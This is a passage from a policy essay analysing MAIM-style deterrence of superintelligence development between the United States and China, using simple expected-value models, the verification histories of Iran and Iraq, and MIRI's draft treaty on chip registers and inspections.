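Deterrence by denial persuades a rival that its plan will fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that even success would leave it worse off. MIRI classes sabotage of an AI project as denial and doubts that it would work well enough, partly because developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games described in MIRI's essay, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed development but never stopped it.

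Physical attacks have similar limits. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In the simulation discussed earlier, attacks delayed development by no more than a few years once superintelligence was close.

A simple calculation shows why delay may not be enough. Let q be the chance that an attack stops the project for good, V the value of success to the state, and C what it loses if the project fails. If giving up is worth nothing and the state cares only about the average result, it will race whenever:

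(1 − q) × V > q × C

A state with a 90 per cent chance of being stopped still gains on average by racing if success is worth more than nine times what it would lose if stopped. The case for MAIM depends on the prize being close to world domination, which is worth far more than a few data centres. If so, the prize that gives rivals a motive to attack also makes the developer hard to deter. An attacker can raise the developer's potential loss by threatening cities, trade or armed forces, but this is deterrence by punishment and carries a much greater risk of war. However, governments often avoid large gambles even when the average result favours them, which MIRI counts as a point in MAIM's favour.

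Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from the RAND researchers, who point out that a state that stops voluntarily ends up about as badly off as one that is attacked, since it loses the programme either way. They reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that races regardless. The state would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it hardened its sites and refused to negotiate, others would have proof of its hostile intentions.

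Hardening a site is poor evidence of hostility. Owners in the Gulf are hardening their sites because Iran bombed some of them. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to attack it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend a more resilient AI industry for the same reason, and state that their strategy is not meant to win the race. A rival that followed MAIM's advice could mistake either policy for preparation to dominate it.

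Mazarr's plan has the opposite weakness, because it depends on the United States and China reassuring each other, and a government can't easily show that a concealed site is harmless. He relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that there is no single moment when a rival is tempted to attack. If leaders in either country came to expect a sudden leap, hidden sites would frighten them more than visible ones.

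### Delaney's estimate

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, identifies three premises behind the forecast that MAIM will slow AI development. He treats the United States as the leading developer and China as the attacker.

| Premise | His credence | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | About 70% | Nuclear weapons may still protect it, and officials may dismiss the idea as speculation |
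| If so, China's attacks delay American development by at least six months | About 60% | China may fear escalation or expect to catch up by copying |
| If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | Hawks may prevail, or developers may continue in protected sites |

The credences multiply to about 25 per cent. Delaney describes the premises as largely independent, but multiplying the credences is valid even if they are not, as long as he estimated each one on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. He says he did, but this is difficult to do consistently because the third premise affects the second. As he notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the credences. Lowering each by ten points would give 15 per cent, and raising each by ten points would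 give 39 per cent.

Taken literally, his second premise requires attacks that cost the United States at least six months, so the 25 per cent is not the chance that a threat alone would work. It excludes the outcome that supporters of MAIM most want, in which Washington holds back and nobody attacks. The same credences imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks successfully and the United States refuses to back down, which could mean a war or a race that continues from better-protected sites.

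### The United States and China as attackers

American writers usually describe China as the attacker because it is behind and has more to fear. But the simulation's modeller considers a Chinese first strike almost infeasible because the targets are numerous and far away. China's threats are therefore most believable when they involve less severe attacks, such as cyberattacks and sabotage that nobody can trace. The United States could carry out a physical attack more easily, but it has less need to while it is ahead, and retaliation would endanger the world's largest concentration of AI chips.

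China probably knows more about American AI development than the United States knows about China's. According to AI Frontiers, lax security makes American AI companies easy to spy on, while Chinese companies work closely with a government that faces few limits on counterintelligence. American analysts can study the models that Chinese companies publish, but these reveal little about unreleased work. The United States, which is better able to strike, would therefore know less about its target.

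China may not need to attack if it can steal or copy what American developers make. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is only about six months behind and think it could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. Better American security would remove that option and might leave China with more violent ones. Delaney therefore suggests that anyone who wants MAIM to work should oppose the highest grade of protection against state hackers. But the same weaknesses would also let in other states and criminals.

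Russia may be more dangerous than the United States or China because it has a large nuclear arsenal and a weak AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja think it might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. An understanding between the United States and China would not remove that risk.

The debate over MAIM is largely American. Delaney's survey draws on the original proposal, its defenders' reply, and criticism from people at RAND, MIRI and his own institute. It includes no Chinese analyses of MAIM, if any exist. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic stakes as American ones. Mazarr reports, at second hand, that Chinese experts do not see a moment of decisive disadvantage approaching and think that using AI matters as much as having the best model. If so, Beijing currently has little reason to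 threaten American training sites.

China's response to American missile defence is a better-documented example of how it reacts to this kind of fear. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* explains that an American first strike could destroy most of China's nuclear weapons, after which a small number of interceptors might stop the rest. Chinese scholars have warned about this for years. China has used diplomacy to oppose weapons in space and expanded its nuclear forces, but it has not attacked American interceptor sites. The comparison is limited because missile defence is a slower and more familiar danger than superintelligence. Still, it suggests that China would first try to make itself less vulnerable.

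### When a threat leads to restraint and when it leads to hiding

The earlier calculation leaves out a third option, racing in secret. Suppose, with invented figures, that success is worth 100 to a state and failure is worth −10. Racing openly carries a 90 per cent chance of being stopped, so it is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, barely better than giving up. A hidden project is slower, so its success is worth only 60, but its chance of being stopped is 50 per cent, which makes it worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 10 = 25. The threat has removed almost all the benefit of racing openly, and the state's best choice is now to hide the project.

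Two changes could make restraint the better choice. First, the attacker could become better at stopping both kinds of project. Hiding would have a negative value if the chance of being stopped rose above about 86 per cent, as would racing openly above about 91 per cent. Second, restraint could become worth more than 25, for example because the rival had verifiably stopped too. A threat combined with a mutual limit could therefore work even if the threat alone would not. In TIME, Hendrycks and Schmidt say MAIM is partly designed to "maintain strategic advantage". If that means keeping the United States ahead, China would gain very little by complying.

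The effect of a threat also depends on when it is made. Underground sites take years to build, so a threat made long before anyone nears the red line gives a government time to dig. Iran had started tunnelling years before the 2025 bombing. A threat made at the last moment leaves no time to dig, but by then the developer may be close enough to finishing to risk a strike.

The threat of a strike most easily restrains states that depend on foreign chips, have only a few large sites and could not hide a project for long. A private company is also unlikely to hide its work, because it needs investors and customers. A threat would affect it mainly through higher insurance costs, nervous investors and its own government. If that government responded by taking over the project, it would have the means to conceal the work.

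Restraint also depends on whether the threatened state believes it will be safe if it complies. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme in December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with the United States and Britain. Scholars still disagree about whether the invasion of Iraq had frightened Muammar Gaddafi or he mainly wanted relief from sanctions. Either way, his programme was at an early stage and relied on foreign suppliers. In 2011, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and North Korea's government publicly cited his fate as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

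## What a strike does to later inspection and agreements

In 2004 Libya proved that it was giving up its nuclear programme by letting American and British experts enter the country and fly equipment out. A government whose training site had just been bombed would find it harder to prove that it was giving up its chips, and would have new reasons not to try.

### How a strike breaks the record

Inspectors checking a limit on AI training need to know how many chips a country has, where they are and what they are being used for. They build most of this knowledge over time by counting the chips once, then using seals, cameras, transfer records and repeat visits to confirm that none has left. The IAEA, which does the same for uranium, calls an unbroken record of this kind "continuity of knowledge". Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* explains that inspectors lose this continuity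 when monitoring stops for so long that they can no longer verify the material's location or condition.

Suppose inspectors have counted 100,000 H100s at a declared site, and a rival bombs it. The owner reports that 80,000 burned and that it has moved the other 20,000 to a safer place it will not name. Months later, inspectors reach the ruins and can identify the remains of only 50,000. The other 30,000 reported burned may have been destroyed beyond recognition, or they may be running in another building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would limit a whole training run to 10²⁴ operations. At the speed assumed earlier for a hidden site, 30,000 H100s would perform that many in about 31 hours.

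These figures are invented, but a fire that destroyed serial numbers would leave a gap of this kind. Inspectors can find uranium particles by swabbing a wall years after a room has been cleared, whereas chips leave no such trace. But chips age within a few years, while uranium enriched in 2025 will still be usable in 2050. Scher and colleagues warn that growth in the world's chip stock offers little reassurance, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

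A strike that interrupts the inspection record usually ends inspectors' access too. Inspectors leave for their safety, and the attacked country's government decides when they may return. In the meantime, it may move its surviving chips to protect them, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is doing so to cheat.

Inspectors also lose other sources of information after a strike. A government that suspects its foreign suppliers of passing sales records to the attacker will buy through intermediaries or from its own factories. Employees face a harder choice about reporting an undeclared cluster, because a report that they could expect to lead to an inspection in peacetime might now get colleagues killed.

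Declaring a site also becomes more dangerous. An attacker could use the addresses given to inspectors to choose targets, and the government has now seen a rival act on that kind of information.

### Iran since June 2025

Much of this has happened in Iran. Before the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency stopped verification when the bombing began on 13 June and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it. This chronology is from the agency's report of 13 November 2026, published in Persian in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

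In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites. Iran let inspectors back into undamaged facilities, including the Bushehr power station and a research reactor in Tehran, but kept them out of the bombed ones, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Later that month, UN sanctions on Iran resumed. Britain, France and Germany had begun the process of restoring them in late August, partly because Iran had not accounted for its enriched uranium. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded a full account, and that same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

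The bombing was not the only cause of the breakdown. Iran had been restricting inspections for years in response to President Trump's withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal, as Kleine Zeitung reports in *IAEA bringt Iran im Atomstreit vor UNO-Sicherheitsrat*. But the IAEA could still account for Iran's declared uranium until June 2025, and it has been unable to since.

The second war, which began in February 2026, ended almost all of the inspectors' remaining access. In June the agency told its members that it could provide no information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts", according to an Associated Press report quoted in JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. By November it still could not verify the 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material. Its inspectors had visited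 Bushehr twice in three months and had seen no other declared facility.

None of this proves that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon. Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile had stayed near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. A year earlier, the agency would have had measurements of the stockpile. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, reports that satellites have recorded vehicles moving near the Isfahan tunnels, but the images cannot show whether the enrichment plant that Iran declared on the eve of the bombing contains nuclear material.

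In November Iran argued that it had no duty to accept full monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for strikes. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, one day before Israel attacked. After the US State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran complained that the money might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi wrote to assure Iran that inspectors would protect confidential information.

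A government with a secret weapons project would make the same arguments, so they are weak evidence of innocence. But the strikes made them more plausible, so other governments now have less reason to treat a refusal as proof of guilt.

The IAEA has few ways to make Iran accept inspections. In November it was asking only for "incremental steps" towards them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In September its board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Of the board's 35 members, 23 voted in favour, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. Western diplomats doubted that the Council would act.

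### Iraq after 1991

Iraq is the best evidence that force can open a country to inspectors. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and kept sanctions in place to enforce it. Inspectors from the IAEA and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), gained the right to search almost anywhere.

Inspectors in Iraq soon found a nuclear programme that the bombing had largely missed. The coalition's target list included two nuclear sites on the eve of the air campaign, but inspectors eventually identified more than 20. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing lorries loaded with enrichment equipment. Three months later, another team spent four days in a Baghdad car park refusing to give back documents about the bomb project. Inspectors then supervised the destruction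 of the main facilities.

Iraq accepted these terms because it had lost a war and needed relief from sanctions. Germany accepted intrusive inspections after its defeat in 1918, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that both Britain and France thought they worked. Isolated raids have not led to such inspections. After the attack on Osirak, IAEA inspectors kept visiting Iraq's declared nuclear sites and reported nothing wrong, while the secret programme grew undetected. Syria let inspectors visit the bombed building at al-Kibar once, in June 2008, and then refused further visits for years.

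Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors even after its military defeat. Coe and Vaynman explain that the office responsible for concealing Iraq's weapons programmes was also in charge of Saddam Hussein's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected. Inspecting his palaces would also have revealed this. The CIA placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq obstructed inspections of the office and the palaces most, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it still had weapons.

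In December 1998, weapons inspectors left Iraq, and the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days because it had not cooperated with inspections. No weapons inspectors returned for almost four years. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but nobody outside could confirm it, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this uncertainty contributed to the invasion of 2003. If they are right, refusing inspections that seemed too dangerous to accept harmed Saddam more than the inspectors' findings would have.

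### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman built a general theory from cases like this. An arms control deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but if the monitoring reveals too much, the inspecting state may do better by breaking the deal and attacking. If τ is the chance that monitoring detects cheating, a deal is possible only when:

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

The lower limit on inspection rises when a state that cheated could arm quickly or gain a lot by arming. The upper limit falls when inspections reveal useful information about other secrets or about how to attack the site. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could keep adding inspectors.

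A strike can raise the lower limit on monitoring and reduce the upper one. The lower limit rises because the attacked government may want the forbidden system more than before. The upper limit falls because the attacker has shown that it will act on what it knows, and because scattered sites require more visits, each of which reveals another location. If the lower limit rose from 0.6 to 0.7 and the upper limit fell from 0.8 to 0.5, no level of monitoring would satisfy both sides. These values are invented, and a strike might not shift the limits that far.

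States have sometimes avoided the problem by limiting only what they can watch from outside. In the 1920s the great powers capped the size and number of their battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to agree on aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military models. A gigawatt campus is easy to watch, as battleships were, while a few thousand chips in a warehouse are more like aircraft. Two rivals might agree to limit campuses and check with satellites. A strike that drove training into smaller buildings would remove the part of AI development that they could most easily have limited without inspectors.

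Better instruments can let inspectors check compliance while learning less about everything else. American officials devised a sensor for the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles that could tell whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Engineers are working on comparable monitors for data centres, which would let inspectors check for forbidden training without reading the owner's code or customers' data. But someone would still have to install the monitor at a known address. The seminar summary in the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* says that monitoring in general can reveal targets as well as compliance.

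### When hiding pays

A small model shows how a strike changes an owner's decision to declare a site. Let G be the gain from hiding it, p the chance of being caught, and L the penalty. On average, hiding is then worth G − pL. A declared site brings no such gain, and it faces a chance q of being struck, with a loss of D, so declaring is worth −qD. Hiding pays when:

G + qD > pL

All the values in the table are invented.

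| Situation | Values | G + qD | pL | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat to declared sites | G = 10, q = 0, p = 0.6, L = 20 | 10 | 12 | Declare |
| A rival may bomb declared sites | As above, with q = 0.3 and D = 10 | 13 | 12 | Hide |
| After a strike, inspectors have also lost track of the chips | As above, with p = 0.4 | 13 | 8 | Hide |
| The attacker then promises to stop, and the owner believes it | As above, with q = 0 | 10 | 8 | Hide |
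| Force threatens only hidden sites | G = 10, q = 0, p = 0.6, L = 30 | 10 | 18 | Declare |

With the original values, hiding becomes the better choice once the chance of a strike exceeds 20 per cent. The fourth row, which matters most for what follows a strike, shows that even a believable promise of no more attacks does not make openness the better choice again, because inspectors are now less likely to catch a cheat. They would first have to rebuild the record, which requires access.

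The last row shows that a threat of force can also encourage openness if it applies only to sites that owners conceal. A rival that bombs any site it can find discourages openness, because declared sites are the easiest to find. In practice, L would also include lost trade and reputation, and some governments would hide a site even if the calculation favored declaring it.

### MIRI's draft agreement

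The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is meant to create the conditions in the last row. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4 in the first section, and further training of existing models above 10²³ operations. Any run above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, which would otherwise allow permitted runs to produce more capable models every year.

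Within 120 days, members would have to put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. Each government would submit a register of the chips' locations, quantities, serial numbers and connections, update it every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

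Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. In the earlier example of a bombed site, the register would still list 100,000 chips, but the owner would be unable or unwilling to show inspectors half of them, so the strike could make the owner look like a violator.

Under the draft, inspectors would monitor declared sites continuously, and a government would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal demand. But the demand would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Both would therefore depend on their own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum.

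One objection to the register is that it would give each country a list of the other's most important targets, but Scher and colleagues intend roughly that effect. In their notes, they describe concentrated chips as "easier to surveil and disable if necessary", which they expect to deter violations. They also think intelligence agencies can already find sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents and probably those of 10,000, so the register would reveal little about the largest sites.

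This reply is reasonable for large campuses but weaker for small clusters. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies could find a site with 1,000 chips, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. A government that feared attack would gain most by leaving these small sites off the list.

The draft cites as a precedent the START I treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons. But each side had submarines that could survive an attack on every silo it had declared. A country that declared all its large clusters would have no equivalent reserve of compute.

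### Force with and without an agreement

If a member or an outsider broke the rules, the draft would allow "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. Except in emergencies, sanctions and other pressure would come first. The attacker would publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

An air raid under these rules might look the same from the ground as the unilateral strikes discussed earlier, but owners of other sites would know the agreed limit in advance and could stay safe by respecting it. After a unilateral strike, they would know only that a rival had judged one site too dangerous, and they would have to guess whether theirs was next.

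The draft only partly secures this difference. A member could attack based on its own reading of the "credible evidence", and the Council would review the decision afterwards. Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States could block it from condemning an American strike on China. The two countries may well disagree, as they did over the IAEA resolutions against Iran in June and September 2026, both of which the United States co-sponsored and China voted against. China might therefore fear an attack even if it kept every rule.

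An agreement could survive some of this fear. With the values in the table's last row and D = 10, declaring remains the better choice until the chance of a strike on a compliant site reaches 80 per cent. If poor inspections cut the chance of catching a cheat to 40 per cent, that threshold falls to 20 per cent.

Scher and colleagues list the December 1998 bombing of Iraq among their precedents for Protective Actions. The bombing was meant to enforce the Security Council's limits, but a long absence of inspectors followed. Agreed rules make force easier to justify, but they do not ensure that the target cooperates afterwards. Delaney argues that a stable balance under MAIM also depends on verification, because rivals who doubt each other's compliance each feel pressure to break out first.

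### Talks between the United States and China

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no specific commitments. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks became more concrete after the Beijing summit of May 2026, where the leaders asked for a regular channel. Axios reported in September that the two countries had agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

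The two governments have no publicly known agreement that limits training or admits inspectors to either country's data centres. A dialogue and an incident channel require neither limits nor inspections, so the governments have not yet had to deal with the conflict between transparency and security.

A strike would probably soon end these contacts. China cut several military channels with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the two sides did not agree to restore them until November 2023. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. An attack on a Chinese training site would be a far greater provocation than either.

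Talks might resume under different leaders. In a later book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and unrest at home can make arms control possible, and that states that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on intensive verification. Crises have also led to agreements. Within a year of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests. But neither country had bombed the other's territory. They also left underground tests out of the ban because these were too hard to detect from abroad.
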